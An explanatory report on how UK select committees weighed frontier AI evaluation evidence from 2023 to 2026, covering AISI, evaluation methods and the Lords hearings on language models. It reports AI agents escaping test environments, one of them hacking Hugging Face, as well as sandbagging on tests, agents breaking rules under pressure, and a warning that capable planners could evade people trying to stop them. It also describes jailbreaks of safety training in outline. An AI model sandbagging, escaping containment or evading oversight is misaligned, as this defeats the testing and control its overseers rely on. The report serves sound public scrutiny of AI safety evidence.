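# How UK parliamentary committees have used evidence from frontier AI model evaluations, 2023 to 2026

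## How select committees work and what model evaluations measure

A select committee of the UK Parliament is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that takes evidence on a subject and publishes recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. Since 2023, several select committees have asked how dangerous frontier models are and what the state should do about them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Part of the answer has to come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold.

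Committees rely on the companies that build the models, academics, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's own testing body, for evaluation results because they do not run evaluations themselves. A witness may describe a test, an accident, a personal forecast and an employer's safety policy, all of which go into the same hearing transcript. A test result usually supports a narrower claim than a forecast does, but supports it more strongly, so the quality of a committee's conclusions depends a good deal on how well its members distinguish between these kinds of evidence.

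### How an inquiry runs

The House of Commons created its present committee system in 1979, and most Commons committees each shadow one government department. Their chairs first agreed a list of core tasks in 2002. They are now reviewing it, according to the Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). The House of Lords mostly divides its committees by subject.

A committee chooses its own inquiries. It normally opens one with a call for evidence, a list of questions that anybody may answer in writing by a deadline. It then questions witnesses in panels and publishes a transcript that numbers each question. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists a typical mix of witnesses for the first Lords hearing on large language models, on 12 September 2023: the chair of a government taskforce, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute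 (the national institute for data science and AI), a Cambridge professor and a company's head of public policy. Most committee members are not specialists. A committee can appoint a specialist adviser, often an academic, who suggests witnesses and lines of questioning and comments on drafts but has no vote.

The staff then draft a report for the chair, and the members amend and agree it in private. Its footnotes let readers check the evidence behind its statements. For example, *Guardrails for growth*, the AI safety report that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, states that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and cites four passages of oral evidence in a footnote. A reader can look up those answers to find out whether a witness was citing a measurement or giving an opinion.

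By convention, the government replies to each recommendation within two months. It can accept the recommendation, reject it, or agree with its aim without committing to action. Either House may later debate the report, but the debate does not bind ministers.

Committees can depart from this sequence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee launched its AI inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Instead of making a single call for written evidence, it planned to keep the inquiry open, issue narrower calls for particular strands, and use letters, visits and short reports as events required. Its first report came out about five weeks after its first hearing, which is very quick for a select committee and leaves less time for outsiders to submit technical evidence and for members to digest it.

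### What a committee can and cannot demand

Committees have strong formal powers but weak means of enforcing them. The Commons delegates to its departmental committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records", which lets them compel witnesses within the UK, as Hannah White explains in *In contempt?*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank. If a witness ignores a committee's order, the committee can ask the House to issue its own. A witness who ignores that too may be found in contempt and formally admonished. The Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* treats Parliament's power to fine or imprison as theoretical.

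Parliament's power to summon witnesses can have little effect, as the case of Dominic Cummings showed. Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before a Commons inquiry into "fake news". He then ignored an order from the House, the first of its kind in nearly a century. MPs found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* recounts that he became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser less than four months later.

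The Commons Privileges Committee, which deals with contempts, later proposed a law that would make it a crime to ignore a summons, according to a summary of the draft bill on Wired-Gov. A member of the committee explained in a UK Parliament transcript that the proposal did not seek power to summon ministers or peers, or to make witnesses answer questions once they had turned up. The Lords felt less need for change, and Lord Gardiner told the MPs in another transcript that Lords committees had not failed to get the witnesses they wanted.

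Select committees find it harder to get evidence about AI because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that these firms are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. In September 2026 it invited four companies to appear (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026), and all four sent representatives, presumably because staying away would have embarrassed them. But a company that comes voluntarily has a lot of control over what evidence it brings, and no select committee can order it to hand over a model for testing. Nor can a committee change the law, stop a release or fine a developer, though it can publish what it learned and press ministers to act.

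### What the tests measure

The simplest evaluation is a capability test, in which testers give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. In cybersecurity, they might build a small network with a known flaw, hide a file on it, and ask the model to fetch the file. Marking is easy because the model either returns the contents or doesn't. Testers can also sort such tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then find the longest ones a model completes at a fixed success rate. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited one such result from AISI. Since late 2024, the longest cyber tasks that the best models could finish reliably had become twice as long every five months. That is roughly a fivefold increase in a year. A capability test is called a dangerous capability evaluation when the ability it measures could cause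 serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Success is good evidence that the model can do the task, provided the model had not seen the solution during training. Success is weaker evidence that the model could cause harm, because a practice network has no security staff watching it and a real attack has many other steps.

A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than success is that it has one. A model with a 9.5 percent chance of success per attempt would still fail thirty times in a row about one time in twenty (0.905 to the power of 30 is 0.05). Thirty failures in thirty attempts therefore rule out only success rates above 9.5 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. The test does not rule out a rate of 1 percent, which would give an attacker who can make three hundred independent attempts a 95 percent chance of succeeding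 at least once.

More attempts would fix only the statistical part of the problem. The testers may have worded the request badly, or given the model too little time or the wrong tools. The same model may later succeed if someone connects it to better software or trains it a little further. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A negative result therefore means only that testers did not find the ability in one model, in one set-up, with a certain amount of effort. People often leave out these limits and say that the model can't do the task.

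Capability tests also leave out the person who would misuse the model. Uplift studies include human participants and measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine. Researchers might recruit a hundred biology students and randomly assign half to use a search engine and half to use a search engine and a model. Everyone writes a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one, and experts mark the plans without knowing who had the model. Because the students were split at random, the model is the likely reason for any large gap between the groups.

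The groups are usually small, so even a large apparent effect can fall short of statistical significance. Suppose 5 of the 50 students without the model produce a workable plan, compared with 10 of the 50 with it. The success rate has apparently doubled, but the difference of 10 percentage points is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Researchers conventionally require a factor of about 2, so they would report no statistically significant uplift, which a committee could easily misread as "no uplift". Even a clear positive result would not show how much the danger has grown, because a good plan on paper is far from a working weapon.

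Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections against misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers, and testers try to get past both. A tester might take a question about nerve agents that the model refuses, recast it as a scene in a novel or break it into innocent-looking pieces, and record how many hours of work it takes to get a useful answer. Getting one shows that the safeguards have a weakness, while failing to get one gives a rough idea of how much work people of the testers' skill would need to find a weakness. The results matter little for open-weight models, which developers publish for download, because users can retrain them until they stop refusing.

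Other evaluations test how agents behave. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Testers might put an agent in a simulated office, tell it not to open a certain folder, and give it a task that would be much easier if it did. They then measure how often the agent breaks the rule. This can show that a model will break a rule under pressure, which a test of skill alone would miss. But the percentage can't be treated as a rate for ordinary use, because it may change with the wording of the task or if the agent works out that the office is fake.

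Incidents should be treated separately from evaluation results, even when they happen during evaluations. Narayan told Parliament about several from the summer of 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. In one case, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The incidents are important evidence that such behaviour can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the operators had not set out to measure escapes. The conditions were also unusual. Operators had deliberately weakened the safeguards in some cases and misconfigured the environment in others, and some models continued to act as if they were in a simulation after they had reached the real internet. Narayan's judgment as a minister was that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but he cited no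 test of this in his statement.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023. Its chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who gave evidence at the first Lords hearing. In November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasised risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

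The institute is best known for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. It also develops Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes use Inspect. They consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

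AISI's testing depends on developers' consent, so committees hear only about AISI tests that developers agreed to. AISI cannot legally make a company share a model, and ministers would need new legislation to give it that power. In autumn 2026, AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this happened after the White House asked developers to hold new models back until US agencies had reviewed them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act if AISI's assessment of a model is worse than its own.

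### The committees, and the reorganisation of 2026

Four committees matter most for this history, and two of them have changed their names along the way.

| Committee | Members | Work on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communications and Digital Committee | Peers | Inquiry into large language models, 2023 to 2024, under Baroness Stowell of Beeston |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Science and Technology Committee before 2023, and again since September 2026) | MPs | Inquiry into the governance of AI, which began in 2022 under Greg Clark; Dame Chi Onwurah now chairs the committee |
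| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (until September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee) | MPs | Hearing of October 2026 and report of November 2026, under Liam Byrne |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | MPs and peers | AI regulation as a matter of human rights |

The names changed because the government reorganised its departments. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out where DSIT's responsibilities went. Science and technology joined business in an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's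 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the next change in AISI's leadership, its chief technology officer's move to a more advisory role.

The Commons then rearranged its committees to match. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), published the day before the vote due on 14 September, describes a plan for Byrne's committee to cover the enlarged BIST and Onwurah's to keep only the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser. By 23 September the AI minister had used the new title of Byrne's committee in a letter to him about AI regulation (Narayan, 2026).

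So Byrne's committee took over the lead on science and, in practice, on AI safety. Formally, the remit of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee covers BIST and its public bodies, while AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. The overlap comes mainly through Narayan, who holds his post in both departments. Byrne's committee still invited AISI to give evidence, so the MPs who questioned the institute most closely that autumn did not have formal charge of its budget and management.

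Onwurah's committee could also continue to examine AI, but it lost a department of its own to hold to account. Its inquiry into AI governance began in 2022, before DSIT existed, when its formal remit was just as narrow. On 4 September 2026, Onwurah wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked him to reply by 18 September, four days after the Commons was due to cut back her committee's remit.

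## What the Lords heard about model testing, 2023 to 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to generate new text. The committee wanted to know what the UK should do about these models over the next one to three years. It questioned 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, according to its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

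Some of those who submitted written evidence thought that testing needed public money. In *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), which reached the committee on the last day for submissions, the Royal Statistical Society called for urgent investment in a new Centre for AI Evaluation. The government had already begun to build its own testing team, whose chair was a witness at the first hearing a week after the deadline.

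### Companies marking their own homework

On 12 September 2023, Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce told peers on the Communications and Digital Committee why the government wanted to test models itself. His example was the system card for GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that March. A system card is a developer's own published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Hogarth thought OpenAI had made an earnest effort to assess GPT-4, and that DeepMind had done something similar for its protein-folding model, AlphaFold. But he said companies could not go on "marking their own homework" (*Large language models*, first transcript, 2023). He was concerned that the state had no way to check their work, though he did not accuse OpenAI of getting any particular test wrong.

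The government did not have the people it needed to test models. When Hogarth arrived, the science department had one researcher with a machine-learning background, who had left a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later he had ten researchers, although private companies could offer such people ten times the pay. Most of what the taskforce had so far spent from its £100 million budget had gone on recruitment. Hogarth said that to find out how much a model could help a hacker, testers had to know how to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job) and extend its abilities. He was also bringing in national security experts, and his advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

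Baroness Harding of Winscombe pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and the staff sounded to her like a single-discipline team. Hogarth replied that he would start with cyber and biological risks, because people in the field were warning about them, and broaden the work later. He also mentioned that one board member was a practising GP. Harding's point matters for the test results because a team of security specialists will mostly look for security harms.

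The taskforce came up again when the Communications and Digital Committee questioned Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, on 28 November 2023. By then it had become the AI Safety Institute. The Bishop of Leeds asked whether the institute employed ethicists, and Camrose did not know. Sam Cannicott, one of his officials, said it would need some for its planned work on societal harms such as manipulation.

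At the first hearing, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, was annoyed by the claim that the government lacked expertise, having advised it himself for seven years. He also thought the taskforce was getting a lot of attention for its size. He put its funding at £100 million over five years, compared with around £7 billion a year for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. On those figures, the taskforce received less than a third of one percent as much a year. He also wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work.

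Ben Brooks, the head of public policy at Stability AI, a British developer of open models, called the methods for measuring a model's reliability "very underdeveloped" and said that nobody had good benchmarks for sensitive uses such as medical advice. He described two methods then in use. Specialists could try to make a model misbehave, as researchers had done the previous month at an event in Las Vegas, where they sent hundreds of thousands of messages to several companies' models. Or testers could give a model a standard exam, such as the bar exam that American lawyers take to qualify. Passing a bar exam is little evidence of how often a model will invent facts when a hospital or law firm uses it.

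Brooks nonetheless expected that developers of the most capable models would one day have to pass an evaluation before release. This was notable for his company, an open developer, to accept. Open developers can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, so any check has to happen before release.

### How dangerous were the models of 2023?

On 19 September, the Communications and Digital Committee asked four witnesses about risk. Baroness Stowell, the chair, began with the debate over whether language models posed a limited risk or an existential one, which the panel took to mean a risk of human extinction.

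Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, considered the risks limited. He saw no strong existential risk that would call for a national response on the level of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He worried about cybersecurity, disinformation and crime, and about people relying on models for medical or legal decisions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for his warnings about AI, said he "would not completely disagree" about the models of the time.

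They differed over what would come next. Russell thought language models were one piece of a puzzle that researchers would eventually complete, and that the biggest missing piece was the ability to plan far ahead in the real world. He compared this with the board game Go, at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat people by looking 60 to 80 moves ahead. For a robot that sends its motors a thousand commands a second, looking 70 steps ahead would cover only 0.07 seconds, which is too short to be useful. People can plan further ahead because they plan in layers. Someone decides to attend a committee meeting and only later works out which foot to move first. Russell argued that machines that could do this would be far more useful and also far more dangerous, since a system that plans well could get round people who tried to stop it.

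Some of Russell's colleagues thought the world had as little as five years to prepare. He was more cautious, but could not say with certainty that it had more than 20. These were informed forecasts, and neither Russell nor Blunsom gave the committee a measurement of how well any model could plan. Peers therefore could not tell from this evidence whether the gap was closing quickly.

Chris Anley was chief scientist of NCC Group, a Manchester security company that helps clients after cyberattacks. He said NCC saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the incidents it handled, though it had heard anecdotal reports from elsewhere of criminals using AI to write fake emails, build fake websites and clone voices. NCC had also researched what language models could do for attackers, and found small gains in efficiency and capability. Anley judged the overall increase in cyber risk to be small to moderate,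 but worth watching because ransomware was already so common.

NCC's caseload was a useful check on the more alarming predictions, though it was probably incomplete, because an investigator who finds a convincing fake email often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The caseload also covered only what criminals were doing with the models of 2023, so it does not contradict Russell, who was mostly talking about later models.

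Two other witnesses had tested safeguards, and both found them weak. Lyric Jain, who ran the counter-disinformation company Logically, said his team had tried a random sample of disinformation prompts on models that were supposed to block them, and 85% got through. He did not tell peers how many prompts the team had used or which models it had tested. The result suggests that the filters were poor, but it does not show whether the output would have fooled anyone or helped a propagandist much. Jain also said that experts believed a campaign that cost Russia's Internet Research Agency $10 million to $20 million in 2016 could now cost about $1,000, but he did not say who the experts were or how they reached that figure.

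Russell reported that several groups, including his own, had found that putting a certain string of gibberish before a question got round a model's safety training. An invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower worked too. Safety training was the main reason a model would refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. Russell concluded that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should be building safe systems from the start.

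Russell wanted the law to put the burden of proof on developers, as it does for nuclear power. A nuclear regulator sets a maximum failure rate, and an operator who can't show that the design meets it can't build the plant. Russell suggested asking AI developers to guarantee that a model would not copy itself, and doubted that any could. He also wanted certain behaviours, such as breaking into another computer, to disqualify a model if they appeared in testing and to trigger a recall if they appeared later.

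Anley preferred to start with the government's existing plan, which left AI to each sector's regulators with some central coordination. But he said countries would at some point need to stop treating AI as a product and treat it as an offensive capability, like the dangerous technologies already under export control. He did not say what test result should mark that point.

### What would count as a pass?

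Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked whether developers should have to test certain models before release when the Communications and Digital Committee met on 8 November, the week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. None of the four witnesses objected to testing itself. John McDermid, a University of York professor who had spent his career on safety-critical systems such as aircraft, called it "necessary but far from sufficient".

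He explained that a language model can respond in so many ways that no one can become confident in it through testing alone. The results also depend on where people use it. A model that gives good advice on treating sepsis in adults may give bad advice on a children's ward. Average scores can hide such problems. McDermid gave the example of a self-driving car, for which detecting nearby obstacles matters much more than detecting distant ones. A car that detects 99 percent of obstacles could still be dangerous if most of the 1 percent it misses are right in front of it.

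McDermid suggested borrowing several practices from other industries. One was the safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety cases grew out of disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. They can include an analysis of the design as well as test results. He thought most unsafe systems he had seen were built as intended but badly designed from the start. Another practice was to install several different components that do the same job, so that one failure does not cause an accident. He believed developers could do this with AI, though few people had explored how.

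Diagnosing faults was the hardest practice to copy. When the UK's air traffic control system failed in 2014, its designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the system so that they could analyse it. If they had only restarted it, it would have failed again in the same way. Nobody could analyse a large language model in this way, and McDermid told peers that he did not know how to make it possible. A tester might find that a model gives a dangerous answer, and the developer might train it to stop, without either learning what caused the answer or whether a different question would produce it again.

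Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of the auditing company Holistic AI, said that in his experience it was quite easy to agree on what to measure but extremely difficult to agree on what score was acceptable. He pointed to New York City, which required employers to audit recruitment software for bias before using it. American auditors had established standards for what to measure and what result to accept. If the UK passed the same law, he said, people would still be arguing about the standard. Recruitment is a fairly tractable case because an audit can compare how often software selects men and women, whereas no comparable figure exists for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

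Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which promotes open AI, said the industry had no standard way to evaluate models. He warned that expensive compulsory tests would favour the few companies that could afford them. McDermid was more hopeful. Car makers compete for good ratings in the NCAP crash tests, and he thought independent AI tests with clear published results could encourage similar competition.

Stowell asked how anyone could test an open model before release when other people would then retrain it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face answered that developers usually published a model card, a short document that includes their early evaluations, and gave researchers access so they could look for problems. These checks cover only the original model, and Solaiman did not claim that they covered retrained versions. She said testers could assess some effects, such as those on jobs, only after release.

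### The government's own evidence

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote to Stowell on 2 November about the new AI Safety Institute. Her letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), contained no test results, but it gave three reasons for the government to evaluate models itself. First, companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality. Second, some tests needed secret national security knowledge, and private firms that ran them might get into legal trouble. Third, ministers could not make good policy about a technology they did not understand.

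On 28 November, the last day of hearings, the Communications and Digital Committee asked Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, whether the UK had credible warning indicators for AI risks. A warning indicator is a measurable sign, agreed in advance, that a serious risk is getting closer. McLean said there were none yet for catastrophic risks, which the committee's report later defined as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. She said nobody had an "engineer's description" of the steps from the present to such a disaster.

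She compared this with pandemics, her own field. She could describe in detail what would have to happen for a single case of swine flu to become a pandemic, and therefore what to watch for at each stage. Without a similar account for AI, a rising test score is hard to interpret. If a model doubled its score on a biology exam, for example, that would be alarming only if a lack of the knowledge tested had been holding attackers back.

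McLean also criticised the science, saying that in most fields it is shameful to publish an experiment that others cannot reproduce, but that AI safety research had no such tradition. She thought researchers were better at measuring misinformation than catastrophic risks, and still not very good at measuring how accurate models were. She said experts disagreed so widely partly because there was "not that much evidence".

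Harding asked what it would mean to regulate language models like medicines. McLean had heard vigorous arguments against the comparison but went along with it. She said a new drug goes through test-tube experiments, then usually animals, then a very small number of people, before any large trial. AI did not yet have an equivalent of even those early stages, and the AI Safety Institute's job at that point was to invent them. Her answer went further than Hogarth's complaint in September that the wrong people were assessing the models, because she was saying that no proper test existed yet.

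McLean told peers that the government had published a risk register for language models. A footnote to the transcript corrects this, stating that the document was a paper written for the Bletchley summit and that the science department planned to publish a register in 2024.

Camrose followed her that afternoon. Harding asked what the institute had delivered, and Camrose reminded her that it was about a month old in its present form. He said it was continuing its work on evaluation, recruiting staff, looking for a chief executive, preparing for the next summit and hosting an international scientific report led by Bengio. He did not mention any test results. Cannicott then told peers that evaluating frontier models "really only sits in the hands of industry", although the institute was building the capacity to form an independent view.

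Hogarth, McLean and Camrose all gave evidence without reporting the result of any government test, and Cannicott's answer largely explains why. There may have been classified findings that a public hearing would not have revealed, since McLean said that government work on what bad actors might do was continuing "behind wires". But the peers who had to judge the risk relied on developers' published tests, academic research and witnesses' opinions.

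The Bishop of Leeds asked whether voluntary commitments on testing were adequate. Camrose said the largest AI companies had agreed to hand over their safety plans and their models for evaluation. These companies were mostly American; one, Mistral, was French, and none were Chinese. He had no objection in principle to legislation, but said the evidence to support it for frontier AI did not exist anywhere in the world. The institute was supposed to collect that evidence, but could do so only while companies cooperated. Camrose thought the government would have reason to regulate quickly if a company ignored its safety suggestions, even without breaking any existing rule.

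Peers asked the department to follow up in writing on how the institute divided its spending between staff and computing, and on the budget and staffing of a separate team that monitored AI risks. They did not ask the department for test results. Camrose wrote to Stowell on 8 December and again in the *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (2024), dated 16 January, less than two weeks before the committee sent its report to be printed. That spring, it was still unclear what Parliament would get to see. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Camrose (2024) said the institute would make its findings available "where it is appropriate", allowing for commercial secrets and national security.

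The companies' written evidence gave the Communications and Digital Committee explanations, forecasts and policy arguments. In the opening chapters of its report, the committee quoted OpenAI's prediction that language models would bring "immense, tangible benefits to society". It cited Google DeepMind on what the models are designed to do and Microsoft on how developers train them. It also cited Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta in support of the view that the UK should encourage responsible innovation. It cited the Alan Turing Institute and the government for the warning that models could make malicious activity easier and might lead to new kinds of risk.

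### Witnesses with a commercial interest

Many of the people who told the Lords about testing stood to gain from what the government did next. Cohere, where Blunsom was chief scientist, sold language models and would have borne the cost of strict rules. Jain's company sold protection against disinformation, and Koshiyama's sold audits, which he admitted to being "a big believer" in. Stability AI, Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face all had reasons to want lenient rules for open models.

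On 8 November, Baroness Harding asked bluntly how far the case for closed models simply reflected their owners' self-interest, and whether the case for open models was just as self-serving. Koshiyama recalled a large IT client that had wanted help in arguing for closed systems. He thought the client had a fair point that a company selling a closed system can pay for outside tests and accept liability if something goes wrong. Solaiman agreed that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of industry, including her own employer. In September, Hogarth had similarly said that companies often released models openly to undermine a competitor, not as an act of charity.

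Peers did not challenge Blunsom or Jain in this way when each gave his estimate of the danger. McLean later warned against reading too much into witnesses' jobs, saying that the split between those who feared dreadful outcomes and those who saw no path to them was not between business and universities. A witness's employer was therefore a poor guide to their view of catastrophic risk. It was probably a better guide to their view on which models the government should regulate, the subject on which the committee questioned witnesses most closely.

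One of the committee's concerns was regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. This was hard to avoid in testing because the people who knew how to evaluate frontier models mostly worked for the companies that built them. McLean wanted staff to move in both directions between regulators and the firms they regulated. When Stowell raised the danger of capture, McLean said the need for expertise was great enough that the government would have to manage the risk. Camrose, whom Stowell also asked about capture, said the government would have failed if the companies that succeeded in AI were simply the ones that had succeeded before. He defended the number of large firms at the Bletchley summit by saying they were closest to building frontier models.

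The most specific case was Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before he took the unpaid job of chairing the taskforce. He told Stowell that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the science department's most senior civil servant, and that they had agreed on steps such as selling shares. Stowell said that the department should publish what it had done, for his protection as much as anyone's. UK Parliament lists a letter from her to Munby ten days after the hearing, a reply in October and another letter from Stowell on 30 November. On 28 November, Stowell told Camrose that she was still discussing the management of conflicts with Munby.

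In its report, the committee described the risk of regulatory capture as "real and growing". It saw open and closed developers as rivals who each wanted rules that suited them. It recommended that the government make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and that the science department and the AI Safety Institute adopt stronger governance and transparency measures. After the government replied in May 2024, Computer Weekly reported that Stowell had written back to Donelan to complain that the government had not done enough to protect competition or to guard important public bodies against capture.

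## The model experiments cited in the Lords report

Government witnesses had given the Communications and Digital Committee no test results, so it relied on published research for much of what it wrote about catastrophic risks from models. In paragraphs 130 to 134 of its report, the committee described how a language model might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, power destructive cyber tools, or cause critical infrastructure to fail. The footnotes there cite three experiments from 2023, along with government assessments, written evidence and some much weaker material.

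The experiments showed that 2023 models could supply worrying information and carry out simple tasks, but usually failed at harder ones. None of the experiments measured how much a model would help someone who wanted to kill many people.

### Chatbots and pandemic viruses

The committee said there was evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them, and suggest suppliers who were unlikely to raise the alarm. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the classroom exercise behind this claim. The committee's footnote lists the paper under Kevin Esvelt, the MIT researcher who conceived the exercise.

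Students and instructors on an MIT course took part, except those with graduate training in science. They formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to find out how a non-expert might cause a pandemic, using one computer with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots. The groups then reported what they had learned, and the researchers based their paper on those reports.

All three groups got chatbots to name viruses that experts consider serious pandemic threats. The chatbots also outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and pointed to published research, though in one case they left out an important technical requirement. They gave most of their answers freely. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

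Participants could use search engines on their own devices, but no comparison group attempted the task with search engines alone, so the exercise did not measure how much the chatbots added. Even a comparison would have provided little evidence with so few groups. In a trial of six groups, with three picked at random to use chatbots, the strongest possible result would be those three taking the top three places. That would happen one time in twenty even if chatbots made no difference.

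Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their work was a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. They did not keep detailed records of the prompts. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics beforehand, which probably gave them a better idea of what to ask than most beginners would have.

The researchers conceded that chatbots could not yet take non-experts through the whole process of reliably causing a pandemic. But they attributed this mainly to nobody having publicly identified a virus that was both obtainable and likely to spread. They predicted that once someone did, language models would make the virus widely accessible. The exercise did not test this prediction, because the groups only asked questions and ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to guide them through a laboratory procedure.

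The committee's wording closely follows the paper's abstract, which makes one claim that is stronger than the results. In the abstract, Soice and colleagues write that the chatbots supplied the names of companies unlikely to check orders, but in the results section they describe only general information that might help someone look for such a company. The committee added that an attack would still require some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. It did not say that its evidence came from about ten people in a classroom for an hour.

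The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, said it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this. It described the effect of current systems on biological and chemical risks as limited, but said near-future systems might have a larger effect. The committee cited the paper several times in its chapter on risk, but left the useful caveat about the studies out of its paragraph on biological release.

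By 2026 researchers were studying the uplift that the classroom exercise could not measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concerns beginners doing biology tasks on a computer. Such tasks can show whether a model helps a beginner solve biological problems, but they are weaker evidence about the practical barriers the committee had in mind.

### A chemistry assistant

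To support its point about expertise and facilities, the committee cited a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, and *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a system called ChemCrow. The ChemCrow paper was an odd choice, because Bran, Cox and colleagues were trying to make chemistry easier to automate and did not study what an attacker would need.

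ChemCrow is GPT-4 connected to 18 tools, including literature search, software that plans chemical reactions, and an IBM robotic laboratory. GPT-4 writes out its next step, chooses a tool, receives the output, and repeats the cycle until it has an answer. If the laboratory rejects a procedure, for example because there is too little solvent, the system revises it and tries again.

ChemCrow planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts. It also helped chemists find a new light-absorbing molecule. They had asked for one that absorbed most strongly at a wavelength of 369 nanometres, and the one they made absorbed most strongly at 336.

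Bran and colleagues then compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on tasks they had developed with expert chemists. A panel of chemists judged whether the chemistry was correct, how good the reasoning was, and how far each system had completed the task. The panel strongly preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 alone did better on some easy ones, such as how to make paracetamol, where it could rely on what it had memorised in training.

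The researchers also used GPT-4 to grade the answers, and it rated those from GPT-4 alone more highly, although they were often wrong behind fluent and seemingly complete text. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model can't reliably grade answers on a subject it does not understand. A beginner who asks a chatbot for help with chemistry may have the same difficulty, which is one reason a dangerous-looking answer is weak evidence of uplift.

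The paper's main text reports no trial with non-experts and no attempt to make a weapon. ChemCrow had a built-in check that stopped work if a request involved a known controlled chemical. The experiment is good evidence that a model with the right equipment could do some ordinary chemistry in 2023. It supports the committee's remark about sophisticated facilities only in that ChemCrow used one. Bran and colleagues thought their system would lower the barriers for non-experts, which if anything counts against the committee's remark about expertise.

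### Agents and autonomous tasks

In its paragraph on cyber tools, the committee described agents that might one day move around the internet with little supervision, carry out sophisticated attacks, use payment systems and improve themselves. It added that, according to recent research, these capabilities did not yet exist, though developers were making progress on the components and sudden leaps were possible.

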